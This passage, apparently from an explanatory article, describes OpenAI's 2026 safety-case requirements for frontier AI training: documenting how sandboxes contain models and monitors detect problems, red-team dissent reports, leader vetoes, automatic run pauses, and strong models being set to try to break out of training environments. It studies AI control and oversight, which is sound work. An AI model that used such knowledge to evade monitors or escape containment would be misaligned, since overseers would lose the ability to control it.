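*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain, in a safety case, why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

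Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the documentation must cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how sandboxes contain the model, and how monitors detect problems. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each has a veto. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

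Like the last column of the date-parser table, the dissenting report is meant to find what would defeat the argument before it happens. But the claims are much harder to support, because maintainers can inspect a merge rule, whereas a claim that a model is unlikely to misbehave during training depends mostly on tests of its behaviour. Training also keeps changing the model, so a case written at the start relies on measurements that gradually go out of date. The guidelines partly address this by requiring a plan to pause all affected runs if a discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

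According to Bu's list, the reviewers who hold a veto are all OpenAI leaders, although internal oversight bodies and auditors also get access to the case. Mowshowitz doubts the plan would be enough but considers it far better than current practice if OpenAI carries it out in full.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment.
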